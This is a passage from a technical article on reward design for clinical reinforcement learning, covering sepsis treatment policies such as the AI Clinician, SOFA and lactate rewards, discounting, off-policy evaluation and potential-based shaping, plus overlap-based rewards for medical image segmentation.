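# Reward design for clinical reinforcement learning: sparse outcomes, overlap scores and competing clinical aims

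## How a treatment or a segmentation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a numerical score, the *reward*. Training shifts the program's behaviour towards the actions that earn the highest total reward. The method needs only a way to score what the program did, whereas supervised learning, the more common method, needs a correct answer for every training example. The score may come long after the decision that earned it. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, see this as the method's appeal for medicine, where treatment is a long sequence of decisions and the benefit shows late.

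In reinforcement learning, designers have to choose the score used as the reward. This is easy in chess, because the rules define a win. In medicine, the result that matters, such as survival or recovery, comes late and only once per patient, so designers often reward something they can measure sooner. They face this choice in drug treatment, especially in intensive care, and in medical image segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour on a scan.

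### One patient with sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids to maintain blood pressure and, if fluids are not enough, vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. How to balance the two is still disputed, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on the safety of such systems. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) turned the question into a reinforcement learning problem using the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions in Boston.

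Raghu and colleagues divided each patient's stay into four-hour windows and summarised each window in 47 numbers, covering age and other background, vital signs, laboratory results, and fluids in and out. These numbers are the *state*. They also sorted the fluid and vasopressor doses given in each window into five levels per drug (none, then four quartiles of the nonzero doses doctors gave). Each of the 25 possible combinations is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The doctors' habits amount to one policy, and training is supposed to find a better one. A patient's full sequence of windows is an *episode*. The reward is zero in every window except the last, when it is +15 if the patient survives the hospital stay and −15 if not.

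What the program learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Its effect is easiest to see in the AI Clinician, the best-known system of this kind, presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021), the system's reward was +100 for a patient alive after 90 days and −100 for a death, with γ = 0.99. If a patient dies at the end of 15 windows, the return from the first window is −100 × 0.99¹⁴, or about −87. If the patient dies after five windows, it is about −96. A late death is therefore penalised nearly as much as an early one. With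 γ = 0.9, the two returns would be about −23 and −66, and a policy could raise its return substantially just by delaying deaths.

The two systems' rewards are also based on different deaths. Raghu and colleagues used death in hospital because they argued that too many unrecorded factors affect survival over three months. A patient who goes home on day 20 and dies on day 60 is a success under their reward and a failure under the AI Clinician's, so a designer who rewards survival must still decide which deaths count.

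How does a number at the end teach anything about a dose given two days earlier? Most of these systems estimate an *action value*, Q(s, a): the return to expect if the patient is in state s, receives action a, and gets the best available treatment from then on. The values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over what may happen next, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. In the final window, Q is the expected final reward. In the window before, the immediate reward is zero, so Q is γ times the expected value of the best action in the final window. Repeating this calculation for each earlier window carries the outcome back to the first dose. The learned policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

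The scheme assumes that the state holds everything from the past that bears on the future (the Markov property). Riachi and colleagues do not consider this restrictive in principle, since a designer can always put more history into the state. In practice, whether the assumption holds depends on the records. The AI Clinician grouped patients with similar measurements into just 750 states. Its developers conceded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that its four-hour time step is "quite coarse", a compromise between the data they had and the speed at which patients change. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues used the same time step and 5 × 5 grid on data from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania, in an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine 2021*.

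### An outline as a series of edits, or as one answer

A segmentation program labels every voxel of a scan (a voxel is a pixel in three dimensions) as inside or outside the target. The result is a *mask*. To score it, one compares it with a *reference outline* that an expert drew. Two scores dominate:

- The *Dice score* is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes.
- *Intersection over union*, or IoU, is the overlap divided by the area that the two regions cover together.

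Suppose the reference contains 100 voxels, the program marks 100, and 80 voxels are in both. Dice is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.80. Together the two regions cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 voxels, so IoU is 80 / 120 = 0.67. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and each determines the other, since IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). They therefore rank two masks of the same image the same way. Neither score depends on which 20 voxels the program missed, although this matters a great deal for clinical value.

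Segmentation has no obvious sequence of decisions, and designers have supplied one in different ways. *Iteratively-Refined Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2019) starts from a rough mask that a user corrects with clicks. Earlier programs had treated each round of correction in isolation, and Liao and colleagues wanted to learn over the whole series. Each voxel's state consists of four numbers: its brightness, the current probability that it belongs to the target, its distance from the nearest click on the target, and its distance from the nearest click on the background. An action raises or lowers the probability by one of a few fixed amounts, and all voxels share a single policy.

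The reward is the fall in cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the correct label. If a voxel is tumour and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty drops from 0.693 to 0.357 and the reward is 0.336. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 gives a reward of −0.336. Without discounting, the rewards over a session add up to the total fall in cross-entropy between the first mask and the last. The program gets feedback at every step, and each reward measures whether the mask has moved closer to the reference outline.

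The system in *MedSAM-Agent* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) works in coarser steps. A language model that can read images operates a separate drawing tool, the Segment Anything Model, much as a human annotator would. It can draw a box, click on a spot to mark it as inside or outside the target, or stop. The state is the history of its actions and the resulting masks. Most of the reward comes at the end, from a weighted sum of the final IoU and Dice, with a bonus for steps that raised the IoU and deductions for using many steps or for making a mask worse than it had been earlier. A related design is common in medical image analysis. *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists several systems that move a box across a scan to find an organ or a lesion and use the change in IoU as the reward for each move.

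It is also possible to do without a sequence. In Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), *CORE-Seg*, the model looks at a scan, writes out its reasoning and delivers one mask. The episode is one answer long, at least as far as the reward is concerned, and there is nothing to discount. For each training image the model produces four answers, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the others:

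advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the reward were the Dice score alone and the four answers scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best would have an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4. Training would then make answers like the best more probable and answers like the worst less probable. If all four missed the lesion and scored zero, none would have an advantage over the others, which is why Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate reward.

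### Learning from records

A segmentation program can safely make mistakes while it learns, because a bad trial mask harms nobody and can be scored immediately against the reference outline. Trying out a treatment policy on patients, however, is infeasible or even unethical, according to Riachi and colleagues. Nearly all work on treatment therefore uses *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns from decisions that doctors have already made and has no data on the result of a dose that they did not give.

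The maximum in the Bellman equation runs over all 25 actions, including those that hardly any patient in a given state received. Q is a guess for those actions, and taking the maximum favours guesses that happen to be too high. The AI Clinician's developers tried to limit this problem by allowing only actions that doctors took relatively often. They reported in 2019 that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the system's recommendation. This is a real restriction, but in the other 237 states, 5% of the decisions or fewer matched.

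Before anyone relies on a policy learned this way, someone has to estimate how well it would have performed, again using records of doctors' decisions. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and there are two basic methods. The first reweights the records by multiplying each patient's return by a weight and then averaging. The weight is the product, over all time steps, of the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. This gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. The weights can become extreme. If the new policy always picks an action that doctors chose half the time, a patient whose 14 doses all match gets a weight of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and a patient with a single mismatch gets zero, so a few patients may determine the result. The second method fits a value function to the records and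 uses it to estimate the new policy's expected return. Its estimates vary less but include any error in the fit. "Doubly robust" estimators combine the two, using reweighted records to correct the fitted value. Raghu and colleagues used one to estimate that their policy could cut hospital mortality by up to 3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%, but no patient was treated by it. All these methods estimate the return, which is the total of whatever reward the designer chose.

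### Sparse, delayed, or aimed at the wrong thing

Critics of rewards in medicine often conflate three problems. A reward is *sparse* if it is zero at almost every step, *delayed* if it arrives long after the actions that earned it, and *misdirected* if the behaviour that earns the most reward is not what helps the patient most.

Survival in the sepsis problem is both a sparse and a delayed reward, which is probably why people confuse the two properties. Because the reward is sparse, a patient with 15 windows supplies 14 zeros and one informative number, so the program needs many patients. Because it is delayed, nobody can tell which of the 15 doses made the difference. Either property can occur without the other. When all four of the answers in CORE-Seg miss the lesion, the score arrives immediately but is useless, which Xie and colleagues call "reward sparsity". If a designer instead rewarded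 every window by the change in a blood marker that rises a day or two after kidney damage, rewards would be plentiful, but each would reflect a decision made several windows earlier.

Misdirected rewards are a separate problem, which more data does not fix. Riachi and colleagues give the example of a two-legged robot that is meant to walk but is rewarded for distance covered. It may learn to crawl, because crawling is more stable. The reward is frequent and prompt, and the robot has maximised it correctly. This is a harmless case of *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

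Sparsity, delay and misspecification need to be considered separately because the usual remedy for the first two can cause the third. Designers add intermediate rewards, and each one may reward the wrong thing. According to Riachi and colleagues, a sepsis reward based only on survival is simpler and harder to misspecify than one built on organ-failure scores, but the program learns more slowly from it and the off-policy estimates are noisier.

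Designers have settled on different sides of that exchange, and five views have formed:

- Reward only the patient's outcome, and accept that learning will be slow.
- Reward physiological progress during treatment, such as a falling organ-failure score, so that every few hours bring some feedback.
- In imaging, reward overlap with an expert's outline, which is cheap to compute and available for every mask.
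- Reward several clinical aims together, for instance covering the whole lesion and sparing the healthy tissue around it, and make the weighting between them explicit.
- Take the reward from clinicians' judgements, either by asking them or by inferring from their decisions what they value.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a higher overlap score in imaging means a better result for the patient. The second is what happens to a measure that looked sound once a program optimises it hard. The third is whether anyone can find a fault in a treatment policy's reward before the policy is used on patients, given that it is learned from old records.

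## The case for rewarding only the patient's outcome

Supporters of outcome-only rewards argue that patients in intensive care want to survive, so a program that chooses their treatment should be rewarded when they do. Komorowski and colleagues gave this reason for basing the AI Clinician's reward on survival at 90 days, which they called "what matters to patients". Such a reward also leaves the designer fewer choices to get wrong. It needs an outcome, a date, two reward values and a discount factor, whereas a reward built from vital signs needs a target and a weight for every measurement.

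The strongest argument is that an intermediate reward builds in a theory of treatment that may be wrong. Sepsis guidelines recommend keeping mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, at 65 mmHg or above. If a designer rewards every time window in which the pressure exceeds 65, the program learns to reach 65 and cannot discover whether some patients do better at 60. When Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019, a trial was testing whether lower targets suit some septic patients better. They also cited trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygen levels as evidence that better short-term numbers can go with worse long-term survival. Blood pressure is a weak example, since they also reported that randomised trials of different targets had found no difference in mortality. Their stronger example is the familiar practice of giving extra fluid because it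 improves blood pressure and urine output, although it may harm the organs later.

### What the AI Clinician study did and claimed

In their 2018 study, Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions from the MIMIC-III database. They took up to 72 hours of each record, from a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after, and described each four-hour window with 48 variables. They added two end states, death and discharge, to the system's 750 patient states. They left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to achieve the outcome being rewarded.

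They used 80% of the patients to count how often each combination of doses in each state led to each other state, then turned the counts into a table of probabilities, in effect a simulated population of patients. They found the best policy for this population by *policy iteration*, which starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The only reward was +100 for survival or −100 for death at 90 days, given at the end of the record.

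Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals, using a version of the reweighting method that scales the weights to limit extreme values. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, but it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the policy recommended.

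The estimate of 84.5 is probably inflated. For a survivor with a full record of 18 windows, the return discounted to the first window is 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. Shorter records allow slightly higher returns, but an average of 84.5 still implies that nearly every patient would live, whereas 16.4% of this group died in hospital. Better dosing of two drugs is unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths.

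The finding on matching doses is also weaker than it sounds, because Komorowski and colleagues averaged the gap between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay. As they later pointed out, a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and then a litre less counts as a perfect match.

### The criticism and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted that in most of the 500 models in the original results, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors did. They attributed this to the evaluation method, because reweighting gives almost no weight to a patient whose doctors acted differently from the new policy. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts in full against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would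 have treated the patient differently. A policy can therefore score well by choosing different treatments from the doctors for patients who are likely to die.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They said the never-treat policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They denied that their own policy benefits in the same way, since it gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. This shows that their policy does not simply withhold treatment, but the patients weighted most heavily in its evaluation may still be less sick than the rest, and the near-perfect score suggests that they are.

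Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using hourly data on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They published the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for much of a 15-hour period while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. They attributed that recommendation partly to the reward, which doesn't include blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They also noted that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours while hardly increasing the dose.

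The objection to the single case is fair, but Jeter and colleagues also made an argument that does not depend on that case. Fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure for a short time but do not treat the underlying cause of sepsis, so survival at 90 days is a remote way to judge whether a particular dose was right.

They also criticize the four-hour time step. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of those hours may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the program could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. Rewarding good blood pressure would not fix this, because the summary does not preserve the order of events.

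Komorowski and colleagues had some evidence for their model of how patients change. When they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This match supports the model's predictions for the treatments doctors gave, but it is much weaker support for predictions about a policy that departs from them. They described the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

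### One result for many doses

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. Suppose a patient receives 18 doses and dies because of the ninth. The return is negative from every window, so on this record alone the 17 harmless doses look as bad as the ninth. The program can identify the harmful dose only by comparing this patient with others who were in a similar state, received a different ninth dose and lived.

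An outcome-only reward requires many patients to compare doses, because patients in the same state who receive the same dose still differ in whether they survive. In the Boston data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. At that rate, a reward of ±100 has a standard deviation of about 78. If one dose gives a survival rate one percentage point higher than another, its expected return is only 2 higher. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 12,000 patients on each dose, even in a randomised trial. A five-point improvement would need about 490 on each. The AI Clinician's training data contained roughly 200,000 windows, spread over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and dose, or about ten windows for each.

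The Bellman equation eases the problem somewhat. It defines the value of a dose by the values of the states the dose leads to, and the program estimates those values from every patient who passed through the states. This pools evidence across patients, but each patient still contributes only one outcome, death or survival.

Rewarding only the final outcome also makes the finished policy harder to evaluate, because the weights used to estimate its performance become more extreme with every decision they cover. The weight for a reward in the third window includes three probability ratios, while the weight for a reward at the end of 18 windows includes all 18.

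### The time step changes the goal

The discount factor, γ, applies once per time step, so changing the length of a step changes the program's goal. With γ = 0.99 and three days divided into 18 four-hour steps, a reward at the end keeps 0.99¹⁷, or 84%, of its value at the first step. With the same three days divided into 72 hourly steps, it keeps 0.99⁷¹, or 49%.

The length of a time step affects how the program compares early and late deaths. With four-hour steps, a death after 12 hours carries a penalty of 98 points, discounted to the start, and a death after 72 hours carries a penalty of 84. With hourly steps, the penalties are 90 and 49. A designer who switches to hourly data for a closer view of the patient, as Jeter and colleagues recommend, also greatly increases what the program gains by postponing a death. To keep the original goal, the designer would have to raise γ from 0.99 to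 its fourth root, about 0.9975.

The AI Clinician receives the reward for 90-day survival when the patient's record ends, which is after 72 hours at most. The discount therefore doesn't depend on how long the patient lives after that, so a death on day 4 can carry the same penalty as one on day 80.

### Which outcome?

Supporters of rewarding only the outcome disagree about which outcome to use. In the AI Clinician's Boston data, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. The policy was penalised for deaths within 90 days, and about three in five of those happened after the patient had left intensive care.

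Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use a reward of ±100 based on death in intensive care as one of the baselines for their own design. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it can control. If it is penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, it may learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake, and become too cautious. They are right that much can happen after discharge that no earlier dose influenced, and every such event adds noise to a reward based on later deaths. The predicted caution is less certain, because a policy that only sets doses cannot decide to keep a patient in the unit. The shorter horizon also misses delayed harm. If too much fluid damages a patient's organs and the patient dies on day 50, after discharge, the policy still receives the full reward for survival.

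The available data may determine which outcome researchers use. The database of 128 hospitals did not contain survival at 90 days, so Komorowski and colleagues used death in hospital there instead. They had trained the policy on 90-day survival and so tested it on a different outcome, although they first checked that the method also worked with hospital deaths in the Boston data.

Another objection to every version of the survival reward is that it treats all survivors alike. A patient who walks home and one who leaves on permanent dialysis both earn +100. Nanayakkara (2022) points out in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* that "not all survivors are the same", since many people who survive sepsis return to hospital or die early. Riachi and colleagues note that a binary reward also leaves out secondary aims, such as a shorter stay or a lower cost.

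A designer could respond by grading the end reward, with +100 for a return to independent life and, say, +40 for survival with permanent care. This would still reward only the outcome, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made the reward attractive. The designer would have to decide how much a life with disability is worth compared with death, and would need records of how patients fare after discharge.

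### Learning which treatments to avoid

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. Showing that a treatment is the best requires knowing what would have happened under all the others, which the records do not contain, but records of patients who received a treatment may be enough to show that it often ends badly.

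Fatemi and colleagues define a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die regardless of treatment, and a *rescue state* as one from which some sequence of treatments leads to recovery with certainty. They find both with two separate learning problems that reward only the outcome and use no discounting (γ = 1). The reward is −1 for a death in the first problem, +1 for a recovery in the second, and zero otherwise.

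The lack of a discount gives the values a plain meaning. Let Q_D(s, a) be the action value in the problem that penalises death. Fatemi and colleagues prove that

−Q_D(s, a) = P + F + M

where P is the probability that treatment a leads straight to a dead-end, F is the probability of immediate death, and M is the probability that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. The sum is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. In a dead-end it is exactly 1 for every treatment. With γ = 0.99, a dead-end 18 steps before death would have a value of only −0.84, which would look the same as a state with a 16% chance of survival.

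From this follows a limit on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment is 80%, a policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. The limit does not require a separate estimate of P, which nobody can observe. Since M cannot be negative, 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − (P + F), so a policy that respects the limit also chooses risky treatments rarely enough.

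The rule cannot be followed in a dead-end, because the limit is zero for every treatment and a policy has to choose something. It is useful in the states just before, where a warning can still change the result. In intensive-care records of septic patients, the method classed 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died as having reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The estimated values also showed serious deterioration four to eight hours before doctors intervened.

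Both findings rely on neural networks that estimate Q_D from old records, and nobody has confirmed the findings by treating patients differently. Fatemi and colleagues expect the networks to overestimate values, as such networks commonly do. Overestimation would make the method miss dead-ends more often than it raises false alarms.

### Replacing the discount with the risk of death

Nanayakkara keeps the goal of survival but removes the fixed discount factor. The method uses the *hazard* h(s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a dies within the next time step. A patient survives the stay by surviving every step of it, so the probability of survival is the product of the terms 1 − h. With hazards of 1%, 2% and 1% over three hours, it is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 96%. The policy should make this product as large as possible, and the action value becomes

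Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

with a value of 1 when the patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 at death. This is the usual Bellman equation with no intermediate rewards and with 1 − h in place of γ.

In principle, the change solves two of the problems above. The value is a probability of survival, which a doctor can interpret directly, and the length of the time step no longer changes the goal, because the survival probabilities for each of four hours multiply to give the probability for the whole four hours. Although the reward is still sparse, every step now carries information about how ill the patient is.

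That information comes from a second model, which predicts the hazard. Nanayakkara's data covered 18,472 patients in hourly steps, and only 0.07% of the steps ended in death. To give the hazard model enough examples of death, Nanayakkara heavily oversampled patients who died. Unless a later step corrects for this, the predicted hazards will be too high and the values will not be true probabilities. The data also excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, who are among those for whom the choice of outcome matters most.

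Nanayakkara compared the survival method with an ordinary reward of +1 for release and −1 for death. After rescaling all values to run from 0 to 1, the ordinary method gave patients in their last 24 hours before death a median value above 0.75, as though most of them would live. The survival method clearly separated these patients from those who recovered. Some of this advantage is built in, because the survival method includes a model trained to predict death. Predicting death well does not necessarily produce a policy that prevents it. Under both methods, the recommended treatments changed from one pass through the training data to the next, so Nanayakkara averaged the results of three passes.

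Nanayakkara does not claim that the learned policy makes better decisions than doctors, and the policy's recommendations give reason for caution. It advised neither fluids nor vasopressors in 60% of states, whereas doctors gave neither in 28%. This may be because the sickest patients receive the most drugs and die most often, so a program rewarded only for the outcome can wrongly learn that the treatment causes death.

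## The case for rewarding physiological progress during treatment

After starting a vasopressor, intensive care doctors watch the patient's blood pressure, urine output and blood tests over the next few hours and adjust the dose accordingly. Supporters of intermediate rewards think a program should learn from the same signs, because a change in the patient within four hours is more direct evidence about the last dose than whether the patient is alive at 90 days. In *MEDR*, Xu and colleagues use "superstitious learning" to describe what a program learns when robust patients survive poor treatment and very sick ones die despite good treatment.

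The argument depends on physiological signs reliably predicting the patient's outcome, and the trials Komorowski and colleagues cited cast doubt on this. Most designers have therefore kept a final reward for survival and added smaller rewards during treatment.

### The SOFA and lactate reward

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, designed the best-known reward of this kind. They used the same patients and doses as in their survival-only system, and added rewards for two measurements. One is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, so that 24 is the worst possible total. The other is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The reward for each four-hour window except the last is

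r = −0.025 · [SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] − 0.125 · (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The prime marks the value in the next window. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. Tanh stays close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones, so lactate cannot add or subtract more than 2 in one window. The final reward is still ±15.

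Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 10 to 8 while lactate falls from 4.0 to 3.5 mmol/L. The reward is 0.25 for the SOFA change plus 0.92 for the lactate change, or 1.17. If neither measurement changes, the reward is −0.025.

Since one SOFA point is worth 0.125, the penalty for a death equals 15 / 0.125 = 120 SOFA points, or five times the whole scale. The gap between survival and death is 240 points. Going from the worst possible score to a perfect one would add only 3 to a patient's total reward. Raghu and colleagues intended this imbalance and kept the intermediate rewards small so that they would not "eclipse" the final one.

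Lactate affects the reward much more than SOFA does. If lactate enters the formula in mmol/L, the usual unit, a rise of 1 within a window lowers the reward by 1.52, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. The designers wrote that the formula penalises high SOFA scores, but a patient who stays at 20 loses the same 0.025 per window as a patient who stays at 2.

Raghu and colleagues warned that numerical estimates of their policy's value might be unreliable, so they mainly compared its doses with the doctors'. Among patients with SOFA scores of 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the doctors had given the doses the policy recommended. Above 15, this pattern disappeared, and the policy recommended lower doses than the doctors gave. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such patients and advised against relying on the policy for them.

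Gottesman and colleagues offer a different explanation, which Riachi and colleagues report. Doctors treat the sickest patients aggressively, and these patients have high SOFA scores, which the reward penalises. Aggressive treatment therefore looks bad, and the records contain no untreated patients of the same severity to show that withholding treatment is worse. The point about missing comparison patients is convincing, but the SOFA penalties are probably too small to make treatment look bad. Staying at a high score for 17 windows reduces a patient's total reward by 0.425, whereas death reduces it by 15. The deaths of the sickest patients probably did more to make treatment look harmful, as they can under a survival-only reward.

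### How many SOFA points is a death worth?

Later designers kept the form of the reward but changed the constants. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a final reward of ±25 and a penalty of 1 for each point SOFA rises, so a death counts as much as 25 SOFA points. In *TECM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who developed sepsis after surgery. They rewarded each one-point fall in SOFA with 1 and penalised death with 15, so a death counts as much as 15 SOFA points. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) uses the constants of Raghu and colleagues but bases the final reward on survival at 90 days. Its printed formula multiplies the change in SOFA by 2 instead of 0.125, presumably by mistake. That formula would make a death count as much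 as 7.5 SOFA points.

These differences can reverse which actions maximize reward. The 2022 reward also subtracts a tenth of the current SOFA score at every step, which is 1 per step for a patient who stays at 10. If this patient is certain to die and γ is 0.99, postponing death by one step reduces the discounted death penalty by about 0.25 but adds a SOFA penalty of 1, so the total reward is higher if the patient dies sooner. With the constants of Raghu and colleagues, the same delay reduces the death penalty by 0.15 and adds a SOFA penalty of 0.025, so the total reward is higher if the patient dies later.

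In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) reused all three terms for sepsis, with weights chosen by clinicians. Their program learns a patient simulator from 21,233 records and trains partly on simulated stays. They estimated that its policy would reduce mortality from about 23% under the doctors to 14.25%, but this estimate falls outside its own published 95% interval of 14.6% to 17.5%.

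The method behind the estimate is a bigger concern. Xu and colleagues plotted mortality against expected return under the doctors' treatment, then read off the mortality that corresponded to their policy's return. But the return includes the SOFA and lactate rewards, so a policy that lowered lactate without saving anyone would have a higher return and therefore a lower estimated mortality.

### Intermediate rewards that leave the goal unchanged

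Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that there is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how well the patient is doing. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. To see why it is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with the usual discounting:

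[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum *telescopes* to its two end terms. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the patient's initial state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

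The argument works from any state, not just the first. As *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) sets out, the best action values with shaping are

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The term Φ(s) is the same for every action a, so it does not change which action has the highest value.

An example shows how the correction at the end works. Suppose Φ is −0.125 times the SOFA score, rising to zero at discharge or death, and γ = 1 for simplicity. One patient's score goes from 10 to 8 to 5 before discharge, which gives shaping rewards of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.625. Another patient's score goes from 10 to 12 to 14 before death, which gives −0.25, −0.25 and 1.75. Both sets add up to 1.25. The reward of 1.75 at death offsets the earlier penalties for the patient's decline, so the two patients' total rewards differ only by the survival reward.

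The condition on the final state is easy to break. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why it matters. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract the potential it added. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers training that cuts episodes off at a fixed length, where the last state may have any potential and the best policy can change. Sepsis data have this problem because records usually stop 48 hours after onset, whatever the patient's condition.

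Even if every final state has the same potential, shaping can change which policy is best when that potential isn't zero and episodes vary in length. With a final potential of 5 and γ = 0.99, the discounted final potential is 4.75 after five windows and 4.17 after 18, so ending the stay early earns more reward.

The theorem also has a converse. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential-based shaping is the only way to add rewards for moves between states that guarantees the same best policies in every problem, apart from rescaling the original reward. Other additions may be harmless in a particular problem, but the designer can't be sure without knowing how patients respond to treatment.

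The main benefit of shaping is faster learning. If Φ were the true value of each state, a program could judge a dose from the next state, without carrying the outcome back through 18 windows. Nobody knows the true values, but Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death instead. For simple Q-learning, shaping amounts to using Φ as the program's first guess.

Shaping, however, adds no information about survival. It doesn't change the difference in value between two doses or, for patients who start in the same state, the spread of their returns. A researcher who compares doses by averaging whole returns therefore needs as many patients as without shaping. For SOFA or lactate to do more than speed up learning, a designer has to let them change the goal and then defend the new goal on clinical grounds.

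### Testing the sepsis reward

Riachi and colleagues point out that the reward used by Raghu and colleagues is not potential-based. Its three terms differ greatly in how far they depart from that form.

The term for the change in SOFA comes close, since it equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = −0.125 · SOFA and lacks only the factor γ. With γ = 0.99, omitting that factor acts as a small extra penalty on the score, about 0.0125 per window at a score of 10. A larger departure occurs in the last window, where the reward of ±15 replaces the intermediate reward and nothing cancels the accumulated change in potential. Without discounting, a survivor whose record ends at a score of 4 receives 0.75 more than one with the same starting score whose record ends at 10. Some clinicians would want the goal to include that difference, which is small compared with the 30 points between survival and death.

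The penalty for an unchanged score does not fit potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, shaping must give zero reward when a patient stays in the same state, but this term subtracts 0.025. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 2.5 in every state with a score above zero would produce the 0.025 penalty, but it would also produce that penalty when the score falls from 10 to 9, where the term is zero.

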